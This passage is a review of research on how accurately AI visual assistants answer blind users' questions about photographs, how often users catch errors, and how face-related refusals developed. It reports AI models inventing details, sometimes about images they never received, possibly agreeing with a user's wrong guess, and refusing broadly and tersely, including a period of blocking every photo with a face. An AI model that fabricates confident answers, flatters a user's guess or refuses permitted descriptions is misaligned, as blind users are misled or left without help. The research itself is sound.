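Most tests on VizWiz report a single score for good and bad photographs together, but Garg and colleagues scored them separately. They selected 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products, annotated each for blur, poor framing, rotation and other defects, and tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B on them. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer versions have since replaced the two commercial ones.

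GPT-4.1 performed best. It identified 98% of the products in photographs without defects, 75% in photographs with at least one defect, and 69% in photographs with several. Errors were therefore about twelve times as likely when a photograph had at least one defect. A user who has had many correct answers from clear photographs may reasonably come to trust the assistant, and has no direct way to tell when a photograph is blurred and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

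Sighted people could recognize some photographed products that none of the four models identified fully and accurately. The study's examples include a soup can, a box of cake mix and a pharmacy's own-brand skin cream. A volunteer on a video call could have identified them. The models were also less accurate on curved can labels and the dense text of nutrition panels, where people look for allergens.

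Comparing different photographs can't entirely prove that blur caused the errors, since people may take worse pictures of things that are hard to identify anyway. Garg and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of defects from those of content. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, give more direct evidence because they degraded the same images themselves. They added motion blur or darkness to street scenes, or covered up to a quarter of the picture, and found that models began to mention objects that were not there and to omit pedestrians and traffic signs. The pictures came from driving research and the models were older, so the study supports the claim that degrading an image causes errors but provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in a kitchen.

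Software can detect many of these defects without identifying the product, so an app could prompt the user to take another photograph before the model answers.

### The models of late 2026

No published study appears to have tested the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, on photographs taken by blind people. The closest evidence comes from two tests of models that are now at least a generation old, one by Garg and colleagues and one by Rodriguez and Rohrbach in April 2026. In the Rodriguez and Rohrbach test, Gemini 3 Pro had to withhold most of its answers to VizWiz questions to keep errors down.

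*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google project published in November, tested 18 current models on easier pictures, using 544 simple questions. Typical tasks were to count mugs, read distorted text or say which way an arrow points. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a single answer was right and how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

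The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on single tries. On the stricter measure, which requires 16 correct answers in a row to the same question, they averaged 86%, from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra down to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Some drop is expected with repeated tries. If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions.

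The clustering of errors limits how well users can catch them by cross-checking. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking the same model again can expose only the second kind of error. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions, so a second app may repeat the first one's mistake. In one group of four variants of a question about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, but models had little trouble with the other three.

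Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, most often a misjudged position or direction (31%) or a miscount (23%). A second AI judge put the visual share at 72%. Among the nine best models, scores for the vision questions on the strict measure ranged from 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Human volunteers, by contrast, did best on the visual questions, and counting and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for them. Blind users often ask for help with both.

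Giving the model more time to reason before it answers helps little with vision. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 points on vision. Longer reasoning can correct a faulty calculation, but it can do little if the model misread the digits.

These figures can't be read directly as an error rate for a blind person's photographs. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, which makes the test harder than a random set of easy questions. On a single try, the best models scored higher than individual human volunteers, who scored about 91% on the original versions of the questions. But the researchers also removed questions with ambiguous pictures, which are a large part of what blind users send. The error rate on blurred labels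 is probably higher than 2–4%, but nobody has measured how much higher.

Models also differed in how often they hedged when they were wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The second judge counted fewer hedges but ranked the companies in the same order. A blind user who switches assistants could therefore find that the new one sounds much more or much less sure when it is wrong, even if the two are about equally accurate. Kelly and colleagues did not label correct answers for hedging, so the figures cannot establish which models are better calibrated. A company's models may hedge often whether or not they are right. Models rarely declined to give any definite answer (4% of wrong answers).

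The extreme case of an unanswerable question is one about a picture the model never receives, and two 2026 studies tested this. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual reasoning tasks with the images and 6.6% without them, which means that the questions do require looking at the images. But without the images, the model made up details in some of its replies. When asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported this, it described torn-away banks, exposed roots and uprooted trees.

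*MIRAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, an older model, on questions about images without providing the images. In most categories, the model was more accurate when the researchers asked as if an image were attached than when they told it there was none and asked for its best guess. The paper attributes this to the model using hidden patterns in the questions when it is not told that the image is missing. If so, part of a model's score on an ordinary image test can come from the wording of the questions, and guessing from the wording does not help a user whose thumb covered the lens.

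### What a score leaves out

All of these tests penalize wrong answers equally, whatever they are about. Mistaking navy for black lowers a VizWiz score as much as mistaking one medicine for another. The scores also don't reflect how easy an error is to catch. In 40% of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Users are less likely to catch these near misses because they sound plausible, though on a test they make the model look close to correct.

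Most of these tests also stop after one question and one reply, whereas people in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diary study usually asked follow-up questions. Benchmarks don't record whether the person then took another photograph, smelled the jar, phoned the pharmacy or swallowed the pill. Two assistants with the same score could lead to very different amounts of harm if users of one noticed most of its errors and users of the other did not.

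## Experiments on whether blind users notice wrong answers

People can't report the errors they missed, so interviews and surveys can't show how many wrong answers blind users believe. Measuring that takes an experiment in which the researchers know the right answer and ask participants what they think. Few such experiments exist. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) reports the most direct one.

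### An app that was wrong about a quarter of the time

Twelve people aged 32 to 70 took part at home. Three were totally blind, five had some light perception and four were legally blind. The researchers delivered 15 grocery products, an iPhone with a purpose-built recognition app, and camera glasses that let the experimenter watch by video call. Some products were hard to tell apart by touch, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, or two flavors of the same sparkling water.

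The experimenter listed all 15 products. The participant then picked one at random, photographed it and heard the app's label in a synthetic voice. When the app's confidence was too low, it answered "Don't know," and the participant took more photos until it gave a label. The participant then judged whether the label was right and said how certain they were. Everyone went through the 15 products twice, for 30 trials in all.

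The app used InceptionV3, an image classifier that picks one label from a fixed list and is much simpler than a multimodal model. The researchers had trained it further on 3,375 photographs that blind people had taken of these products, but only 76% of its labels were correct.

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors.

| Label and judgment | Average trials per person | Share in which the person was certain or very certain |
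|---|---|---|
| Right label, accepted | 21.83 | 90% |
| Wrong label, accepted | 3.67 | 84% |
| Wrong label, rejected | 3.17 | 76% |
| Right label, rejected | 0.83 | 40% |

(The published averages add up to 29.5 trials, slightly short of 30.)

Participants caught some of the app's wrong labels and rarely rejected right ones. The labels they accepted were right 86% of the time, compared with 76% for the app alone. But how certain they felt barely indicated whether an accepted label was right. If they had acted only on the accepted labels they felt certain about, 13.6% would have been wrong instead of 14.4% (calculated from the table).

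Practice did not help participants catch errors either. They caught 51% the first time through and 46% the second, a difference that could be due to chance. They decided faster the second time (in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8) but felt less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product a different label. Eight of the 12 participants still disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

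### "Don't know" made people try again

The app answered "Don't know" 216 times, and participants repeated the photo without changing anything only 10 times. In 119 cases they rotated the product to show another side. In 29 they moved the camera around it, and in 24 they changed the background, usually by moving the product somewhere else. They also changed their grip (17 cases) or the distance to the camera (11). These are sensible ways to get a better photograph, though none of the participants had expertise in machine learning.

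All of these responses came after an abstention, when participants knew that the photo had failed. A wrong label gave no such warning. To catch one, participants had to compare it with the product's weight, texture or shape, or with what the app had said about other products. One person could easily tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because broth is more liquid. Another noticed a mistake only when the app said "apricot" again for her second can of sparkling water. She then knew that one of the two labels was wrong, but would not have known if she had owned only one can.

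Abstaining also inconvenienced users fairly little in this experiment. In trials where the app abstained, it did so about twice on average before producing a label. That is a small inconvenience when photographing a can on a table, but it would be larger for someone holding up a letter or standing at a bus stop.

### How blind and sighted people rated the same answers

Huh and colleagues collected full-sentence answers, which are closer to what assistants give today. They asked 20 blind and low-vision people, 16 of them totally blind, and 20 sighted people to rate a sample of the answers from human experts, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. Both models date from late 2023.

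Blind raters gave the answers an average plausibility score of 0.84 out of 1, and scores were high for all three sources. Sighted raters who could see the photographs scored Gemini's answers significantly lower for correctness. Huh and colleagues conclude that blind people tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted people did.

This doesn't show that blind people are more gullible, because the sighted raters could see the photographs and were rating correctness rather than plausibility. Sighted people also miss errors when they have to rely on hearing. Hong and Kacorri cite an earlier speech recognition experiment with 12 blind and 12 sighted people, which found that users miss more than half of the errors when they have no visual cues.

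With one of the photographs, a blind person had asked for the expiration date on a package of non-dairy cheese. GPT-4V replied that the image was too blurry to read, and the human expert wrote that the date was not visible. Gemini answered "06 05 2023." The VizWiz photographs are from before 2018, so the package is very unlikely to have carried that date. But the answer's wording would have given someone who heard it in 2023 no reason to doubt it.

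In interviews afterward, the blind raters said detail increased their trust in an answer and expressions of uncertainty reduced it. GPT-4V's answers averaged 73 words and often mentioned poor image quality, so they gained trust from their detail but lost some from their hedging. Gemini's answers averaged 16 words and rarely hedged, and the raters trusted them despite their brevity. A company that compared the models only by asking blind users how plausible the answers sounded would have seen little difference, and might have concluded that GPT-4V should hedge less.

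### Why fluent errors pass

A person who can't see the photograph can still compare an answer with what they already know, the object in their hand and the rest of the description. An error that fits all of these will go unnoticed. In *SPICA*, Ning, Wimer and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that let 14 blind and low-vision people pause a video and explore the objects in it. One participant noticed a mismatch when the software told her that there was an accordion in a kitchen scene. "I feel that's probably not," she said, and guessed that it was a cutting board or a washcloth.

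Her reasoning was sound but had two weaknesses. She could infer from it that the label was probably wrong, but not what the object was. It would also have led her to reject a correct label if someone had left an accordion on the counter.

If the software had reported a toaster instead of a cutting board, she would probably have believed it. Multimodal models tend to make this kind of error when they guess from an unclear photograph, as with the drug strengths earlier. Their guesses tend to sound right because they are based on much the same regularities as the listener's sense of what is plausible. In their diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found errors like this in everyday use, such as a wrong address or a wrong cooking time in a recipe. Specialist knowledge helps users catch some of them. One person interviewed by Dey and colleagues knew the subject well enough to catch a wrong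 measurement without any warning from the system.

Blind people don't always notice an error that clashes with the context, because they can explain the clash away. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) found that blind people filled in details to reconcile a caption with a post it did not fit. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that participants often blamed minor errors on their own lighting or camera angle instead of questioning the model.

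Detail is a weaker reason to trust a model's answer than a person's, because a person who describes the shadows in a picture has normally looked at it. In an example from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), a model wrongly says that a photograph was taken at noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The researchers also had three models, including GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), answer 500 VizWiz questions and explain their answers, and used software to score from 0 to 1 how well each explanation agreed with common sense. For each model, the average scores for right and wrong answers differed by 0.02 or less, so a listener who used common sense in the same way would have learned almost nothing about which answers to believe.

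Carrying out a physical task can reveal errors that blind users would not notice from the words alone, but sometimes only after they have wasted effort. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people assembled and operated household products using instructions that an AI had rewritten. They usually noticed when the AI moved to the wrong step, and recovered by asking again. When it invented a part, they searched for it. In one task, it told them to listen for a click that did not happen.

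### What catching half of the errors means in practice

Suppose that a tool is wrong in 20% of its answers and that users catch half of the errors. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user catches 10 of the wrong ones and believes the other 10, so 10% of all answers are both believed and wrong. Someone who asks ten questions a day would accept about one false answer a day. In general,

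share believed and wrong = e × (1 − d)

where e is the error rate and d, as before, is the chance that the user catches an error. Hong and Kacorri's participants accepted a wrong label in 3.67 of 30 trials, or 12%, which is close to this example.

The user in the example noticed only 10 errors in 100 answers, so the tool also seems 90% accurate to them when it is 80% accurate.

A better model can make this impression worse. Suppose a new version is wrong only 5% of the time, but its errors are subtler and users catch one in ten. Users then believe a wrong answer 4.5% of the time. The error rate has fallen by three quarters, but the rate of believed errors by only a little more than half. Users now notice one error in every 200 answers, so they may well stop checking. These figures are invented, but the direction is plausible, since many of current models' errors are near misses.

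The average of about one half should not be used as d for every object, because it can come from a mix of errors that almost everyone catches and errors that almost nobody does. Participants could tell tomatoes from broth by feel, while Hong and Kacorri attribute the low detection rate to products of similar shape, texture and weight, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Two strengths of the same medicine in identical boxes are also hard to tell apart by touch. In the earlier medicine example, an assistant that used d = 0.5 instead of d = 0 would give answers it should have withheld.

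### How far these results apply to current assistants

The 49% figure is imprecise because the study had only 12 participants and their detection rates varied widely (standard deviation 32 percentage points). The true average for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. Participants knew that the study was about errors and had to judge every label, which probably made them more alert than they would be while cooking dinner. They also knew that the answer was one of 15 products. But someone else had chosen the groceries, partly for their similarity, and mistakes had no consequences. At home, people usually know what they bought and where they put it. Huh and colleagues' raters had even less information, because they were judging answers about other people's photographs and could not touch or smell the objects.

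The change in technology matters more. Hong and Kacorri's app gave a single label, while a current assistant may give a whole paragraph in which one digit is wrong. Hong and Kacorri expect errors to be harder to find in longer descriptions. A longer description contains more details that might contradict each other and reveal an error, but the user has to look for the contradictions. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) cites ImageExplorer, a system that let blind people explore a picture by touch in layers and made them more skeptical of AI errors than a caption did.

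No published experiment appears to have repeated Hong and Kacorri's test with a model from 2026. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, September 2026) still cites it as evidence that users are almost as certain of wrong outputs as of right ones. The closest update is the single-description condition in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers chose difficult images and told 15 blind and low-vision people to look for unreliable claims, but participants flagged only about one claim for every two images and rated the descriptions 5.78 out of 7 for reliability. The flagging rate can't be compared directly with the 49% because it counts flagged claims, not the share of errors that participants noticed. The results do suggest that newer and more fluent models have not made wrong answers easier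 to notice.

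## What logs of daily use show about accuracy and trust

Logs of daily use avoid the artificial setting of Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment. They record what people chose to photograph, what they asked and what the assistant answered. Researchers who can see the photographs can find errors that the users never noticed. Logs show how often wrong answers occur and which questions produce them, but they rarely show whether the user believed a wrong answer, so they can't replace experiments.

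### Two weeks with GPT-4o

In a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues in late 2024, 20 people used VisionPal, the study's GPT-4o app, a total of 551 times. Participants took a photo, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions in a chat. Afterward, they rated their trust and satisfaction in a short survey. The researchers kept the first description short so that people would ask for whatever else they wanted. They gave the model no other instructions, so the results show GPT-4o's default behavior, not that of a product whose developer had told it when to decline to answer.

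The researchers compared each first description with its photograph and counted the hallucinations. A description scored 3 if it had none, 2 if it had one and 1 if it had more. For each follow-up question, they first decided whether the photograph held enough evidence for an answer. It did for 549 of the 626 questions, and they sorted the replies to those 549 into seven categories. Three researchers coded two people's diaries together and divided up the rest, and one of them reviewed all the codes.

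Of the 550 first descriptions, 505 (91.8%) contained no hallucination, 41 contained one and four contained more. Follow-up answers were much less accurate.

| Reply to an answerable question | Number | Share of all 549 | Share of the 468 that got an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% | 66.5% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% | 9.2% |
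| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% | – |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% | – |
| Technical failure | 18 | 3.3% | – |

The two rows with false information add up to 122 replies, or 22.2% of the answerable questions. That figure understates how often the answers users receive contain false information, because it includes questions that got no answer. Of the 468 questions that were answered, 26% got an answer containing something false.

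Neither percentage covers the 77 questions that were unanswerable from the photographs, and GPT-4o tended to guess when text was unreadable. The share of false answers among all 626 questions would range from 19%, if it never made up an answer to those 77, to 32%, if it always did.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between descriptions and answers. Models become less reliable as conversations grow longer, and training on human ratings may reward answers that sound helpful over answers that express doubt. Conversation length can't explain much here, since the average conversation contained fewer than two questions. A simpler explanation is that answering a question is harder than describing an image. In a one-sentence description, the model can mention whatever is clear and leave out the rest. "A box of medicine on a counter" is accurate whether or not the strength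 is legible. When the user asks a question, the user picks the detail, and it is often one that the description omitted.

A person who tries out an assistant by photographing the living room will therefore think it is better than it is. The accuracy of those descriptions is weak evidence of how well it will read a label.

### Reading text went wrong most often

Participants asked most often about text and graphics (156 questions), and these questions also produced the most errors. GPT-4o gave false information in response to 54 of them (34.6%), gave correct or incomplete answers to 64, and declined to answer 28. Of the 118 answers it gave, 46% contained false information.

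The errors were mostly small and often numerical. GPT-4o misread several medicine doses, in one case confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. It also gave wrong oven temperatures, cooking times and portion quantities, and sometimes left a step out of a recipe. A cook may not notice a wrong cooking time until the food comes out raw or burned.

GPT-4o did better on other kinds of questions. It was fully correct on 77.1% of questions about visible features such as color, 68.3% of requests to confirm something and 57.9% of requests to identify something. The score on requests to confirm something is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model that agreed every time would also have scored well. In these questions the user proposed an answer, as in "Are there two men in this photo?", and people often guess correctly what is in front of them.

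Questions about where something was also had a high error rate, 31.8%. But participants asked only about 20 such questions and got seven wrong answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 53%. Location errors are also easier to discover, since the user reaches for the object and it isn't there. Participants were dissatisfied with 20% of the entries in which they tried to locate an object, often because the app had given a wrong position.

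If users caught half of the errors in reading text, as participants did in the grocery experiment, they would accept something false in about 23% of answers about text. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used very different systems. Users probably catch fewer than half of the errors in single digits, which would raise this percentage.

### High ratings and the errors behind them

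Participants rated 446 of the 551 entries. Trust averaged 3.76 out of 5, where 4 meant "trustworthy," and satisfaction averaged 4.13. The researchers found 122 answers with false information, but only 26 entries got one of the two lowest trust ratings. These counts aren't directly comparable, because an entry could contain several answers and some entries had no rating. Still, the difference is large enough that participants probably missed many of the errors or didn't mind them.

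The low ratings mostly came from errors that participants had discovered. Something outside the app exposed the mistake in each of these three cases. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had any blue mold, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it. Another got the wrong airplane seat number and gave a satisfaction rating of 1 because of the confusion during boarding. A third followed the app's directions to a button on a car stereo, but the button was somewhere else.

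Text reading got somewhat lower ratings than other tasks, which Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues attribute to inconsistent reading and unpredictable refusals. Users can hear a refusal, so they trust the app somewhat less after one, but a wrong digit doesn't reduce their trust if nobody notices it. A company that tuned its assistant to raise these ratings could therefore end up with fewer refusals and just as many wrong digits.

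The same team had raised this concern earlier in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They analyzed 60 of the diary entries and warned that optimizing for satisfaction and trust alone could mislead or harm users. One participant asked how much Tylenol to take, a question that calls for medical advice as well as reading. Another was setting up a braille embosser, a printer that produces raised dots, and the app wrongly told him that the ink cartridges had braille labels. He said that it had "failed spectacularly" and kept correcting it, which he could do because he could feel the cartridges himself.

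Trust also changed over the two weeks. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers after a run of them seemed accurate, though some may have been wrong.

The study's design probably affected how participants used the app. All 20 had already used Seeing AI or Be My AI, so they may have been quicker than beginners to suspect a bad answer. The researchers also told them not to make critical decisions based solely on the AI's answers. This warning was ethically necessary, but it probably discouraged some risky uses and prompted extra checks, so the diaries may show less harm than ordinary use would. Participants still asked about doses and allergens. They also knew that researchers would see their photographs. The number of entries per person ranged from 5 to 62, so a few frequent users had a large influence on the totals.

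### The same diary with an older model

The same group had run a similar two-week diary study before multimodal models reached these apps. For *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues gave 16 people an app built on the Microsoft image-description service that Seeing AI used. The app produced captions but couldn't read text aloud or answer questions. Across 316 entries, satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5 and trust averaged 2.43 out of 4. Trust in GPT-4o about two years later was 3.07 when converted to the same four-point scale.

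Accuracy scores also rose, from 1.95 to 2.9 out of 3, but the two studies scored accuracy differently. In the earlier study, researchers judged how well a caption matched what a sighted person would see, so vague captions lost points. In the later study, they subtracted points only for hallucinations. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the change in scoring, though the old captions were clearly poor, since only about a third mostly matched what a sighted person would see.

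With the old model, ratings of trust and satisfaction rose and fell with accuracy. Its mistakes were often so clumsy that people could tell something was wrong, and sometimes they could work out what it was. One woman photographed a church pew and heard "a wood cabinet with a white device and a white device on it." She worked out that the white devices were sheets of paper with notes on the sermon, and gave the caption good ratings. People took about 12% of the photographs to test what the app could and couldn't do, using places they already knew well.

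Testing an assistant on familiar things is still sensible, but people learn less from it when the errors are single misread digits. Someone who photographs their own kitchen will find that a current model describes it well, but they will discover misread cooking times only if they test it on packages whose instructions they already know.

People also drew conclusions from what the old app left out. One participant wanted to enter a chapel only if it was empty. The caption didn't mention any people, so she concluded that nobody was there. The photograph did show empty pews, but a caption that doesn't mention people is weak evidence that none are present. The same inference would be dangerous if someone were checking for an allergen or a step.

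### Nine behaviors for a visual assistant

From the diaries, the interviews and earlier research on human assistants, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues derived nine behaviors that they think a model should show when it helps blind people:

1. **Neutral factual communication.** Leave out emotional or subjective comments unless the user asks for them.
2. **Adaptive communication protocols.** Agree early on how much detail the user wants and how the two will signal to each other.
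3. **Goal-oriented collaboration.** Find out what the user is trying to do and give only the information that serves it.
4. **Content quality guidance.** Explain how to take a better picture in terms a blind person can follow, such as turning a can slowly until a sound plays.
5. **Comprehensive information provision.** Give a best-effort interpretation with caveats instead of leaving out uncertain details.
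6. **Contextual self-awareness.** Act as a supplement to the user's own senses, and adapt to their abilities and situation.
7. **Privacy protection.** Warn the user when a photo contains private information, and help them frame it out.
8. **Transparent uncertainty handling.** State how confident the answer is, and what limits it.
9. **Graceful hand off.** Send the user to a better source when the assistant lacks the expertise.

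The researchers propose building these behaviors into assistants through training, developers' instructions to the model, and settings that users control. They did not test whether such an assistant would cause fewer errors or help users catch more of them.

The eighth behavior would probably help most with the errors in the diaries, provided the warning names a check the user can carry out. The paper gives a good example, in which the assistant says that some fruit looks ripe and suggests checking its softness and smell. The example for the fifth behavior is less useful. The assistant identifies a chocolate cake and tells the user to check the nutritional label for allergens, but a blind person would probably need the same assistant to read that label.

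The third and fifth behaviors also conflict. Someone cooking dinner wants only the next step, but an assistant that mentions every uncertain detail will make that step hard to find. VisionPal's one-sentence descriptions avoided this problem but drew the complaint that they gave too little information, and one participant compared getting the information to "pulling teeth."

### How Be My AI users steered the answers

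Be My AI first gave a long description of every photograph. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers 418 interactions with the app by 11 blind people, four totally blind and seven legally blind. Participants completed 55 interactions in the laboratory, where they learned several ways to direct the app's answers, and 363 during ten days at home. They used versions 6.0 to 6.3, and the researchers had no access to the app's internal instructions.

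The typical interaction lasted three turns, and the longest lasted 21. In the median interaction at home, the user contributed 10 words and the app 160. In the laboratory, the figures were 20 and 242. The app's highest word count in a home interaction was 1,383, which would take about seven minutes to hear at 200 words a minute, though many screen reader users listen much faster.

At the time, users couldn't send a question with the first photograph. They had to take the picture, sit through or skip the general description and then ask what they had wanted to know from the start. Six of the 11 considered this a serious limitation. Most of the time, they then simply asked a direct question. They also developed more deliberate methods:

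- **Narrowing the answer.** One participant repeatedly asked the app to describe one thing "and nothing else around it."
- **Stating the goal.** In the laboratory, another said that she followed a low-carb diet and asked whether a food was suitable, instead of requesting each number.
- **Splitting up the task.** A participant looking for a box asked which shelf it was on, how far along it was and whether anything was in front of it.
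- **Describing the object.** A participant told the app that the sanitizer was the bottle with the blue cap.
- **Putting a hand in the picture.** One person photographed herself touching a bottle and asked whether to move left, right, up or down.

Saying "I'm blind" sometimes helped too. After one participant explained that she couldn't see what was in the frame, the app described objects in relation to each other instead of by their place in the image. This doesn't always work with general-purpose chatbots. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that blind people who uploaded screenshots for help with computer problems still got instructions such as "click the green button," even when they said they were blind.

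These methods make answers shorter and more relevant, but there is less evidence that they improve accuracy. One participant said that splitting up a task was the only way to be sure an answer was completely correct. That may not be reliable, because the smaller questions are about specific details, where GPT-4o made most of its errors in the VisionPal results. Splitting a task still makes each answer easier to check by touch, so it helps more with finding a box than with reading a dose.

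Correcting the app was similarly unreliable. Be My AI told one participant in a supermarket that a dog bed cost $699.90. He asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" and the app then gave the lower price. He was right, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether the app had looked at the image again or simply agreed with him. If his guess had been wrong, sycophancy could have produced the same reply.

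### What failed, and what users checked

Users judged most interactions successful, including 83% of those in which they followed up with up to 60 words. An interaction counted as successful if the user felt they had reached their goal, whether or not the answer was correct, so this measure has the same weakness as the satisfaction ratings in the VisionPal study.

The most common cause of failure was a photo that didn't show the necessary information, often text on a package. Taking more photos solved 66% of these cases. But one participant took three photos of a razor box without capturing the instructions, then gave up. Another tried many angles and distances with a bottle and asked the app how to improve the photo. The app's advice tended to be generic, such as holding the camera steady, when the problem was usually that the object was out of focus or cut off.

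In other cases the app couldn't do what the user asked, such as estimate the size of a sofa or the depth of snow. It also made plain errors, such as giving an expiration date of February 2024 for a bag of salad that the owner knew couldn't be that old. But a few participants accepted wrong answers, typically about complicated layouts such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs.

How much participants checked the AI's answers depended on the task. They were wary of directions and distances, and often confirmed them by walking over and touching the object. One participant checked colors by asking the same question several times, which is a weak check. Participants checked text less often and usually accepted it if it matched what they expected. But for high-stakes items such as medication labels, they preferred to check with a sighted person or a second AI tool. One participant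 trusted packaging text because she assumed the app would not invent information.

In the VisionPal results, GPT-4o gave more false answers about text than about any other category. This is worrying because Be My AI users checked text less than directions or descriptions. The two studies used different apps and small groups, so the match could be partly coincidental. But a plausible reason for it is that print is much harder to check by hand than a direction.

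### Why length hides errors

Long answers can be a safety problem for someone who is listening, as well as a nuisance. A sighted person can skim 160 words, find the number and compare it with the box, but a listener hears the words in order and has to remember the important one while the rest of the answer continues. Screen reader users can go back through a written reply line by line, but this takes time and they need to know which line to doubt. One of the Be My AI users said, "If it's just a lot of information, I can't process at all."

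Longer answers also contain more statements that could be wrong. If each statement has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a reply with 20 statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), compared with 1% for a reply with one statement. Most of those errors won't matter to the user. But accurate details around an error can make it more believable, particularly if the listener can confirm some of them. Someone who knows that a medicine box is blue and sits on the kitchen counter may trust the stated dose because the assistant described both of those details correctly.

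Long answers can also hide missing information. One participant was looking for her television remote and kept getting full descriptions of the room. She wanted the app to say only that the remote was not in the picture, so that she could take the next one. Another participant found that the app repeatedly left out whole sections of a large restaurant menu. She noticed, but a listener who doesn't know how many sections a menu has could easily mistake a long reading for a complete one. Users can also miss a warning that the photograph was blurred if it comes at the end, after they have heard the answer and stopped listening.

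Neither study measured whether people catch fewer errors in longer answers, so this risk is inferred from how people listen and what they reported. Short answers aren't necessarily safe either, since the blind raters in Huh and colleagues' study also found Gemini's short answers plausible.

Participants in the Be My AI study often wanted an overview first and the option to ask for more. For the menu, that would mean hearing the list of sections before any dishes, which would also make a missing section easier to notice. Some wanted a "hurry mode" that gave only the bare minimum. One imagined checking his clothes on the way out and hearing only that there was no stain. An answer that short would be fine for a shirt, where a mistake would do little harm, but the wrong answer about the cheese was also a short, clear "no." Even the shortest answer should mention any limit that would change what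 the user does next, for example that the photo shows only one side of the cheese.

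## Refusals: faces, private documents and other withheld information

A visual assistant may refuse to answer because of a rule, even when the photograph is sharp. Such rules mainly cover who a person is; what a face looks like or suggests about age, race or mood; text that seems private; and images that a filter classes as unsafe, such as sexual ones.

### How OpenAI's rules on faces took shape

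Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which sets out the model's risks and safeguards, reports that testers repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves.

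The app described faces to Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, for a while, then stopped and gave privacy as the reason. *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a July 2023 news story in Deccan Herald, explains the company's concerns. Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using biometric information such as a faceprint, a set of measurements that identifies a face. OpenAI also did not want the model to judge anyone's gender or emotional state. The model could also get names wrong. It recognized mainly public figures, and Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, said it might make up a name for someone "on the threshold of being famous."

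In mid-September 2023, Be My AI began to block every photograph with a face in it. David Redmond, who wrote about the episode for the charity Vision Ireland, describes furious arguments in Facebook groups. Some users had only recently heard descriptions of their own children for the first time. On September 18, Be My Eyes sided with its users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The company said it wanted basic descriptions of faces, not identification, which raises harder legal questions. The next morning, Be My AI was describing faces again. When Redmond asked what had happened, the chief executive confirmed only that it was working and referred him to the statement.

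The system card, published a week later, made the same distinction. OpenAI was designing safeguards that would let Be My AI describe faces without naming anyone. GPT-4V itself would refuse to identify a person, to judge whether two pictures showed the same person, to state sensitive traits such as age or race, or to draw conclusions that a picture can't support, such as personality type. In internal tests, it refused more than 98% of requests to identify people and all requests for unsupported conclusions. OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect" and left open whether blind people should get special consideration.

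OpenAI also scored the style of refusals and counted only concise ones as correct. For requests for unsupported conclusions, further training raised the share of refusals in the correct style from 7.5% to 50%. The example reply to a question about personality was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Such a short reply serves blind users badly because they can't tell from it whether the photograph was poor or a rule prevented an answer.

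### What the companies allow in late 2026

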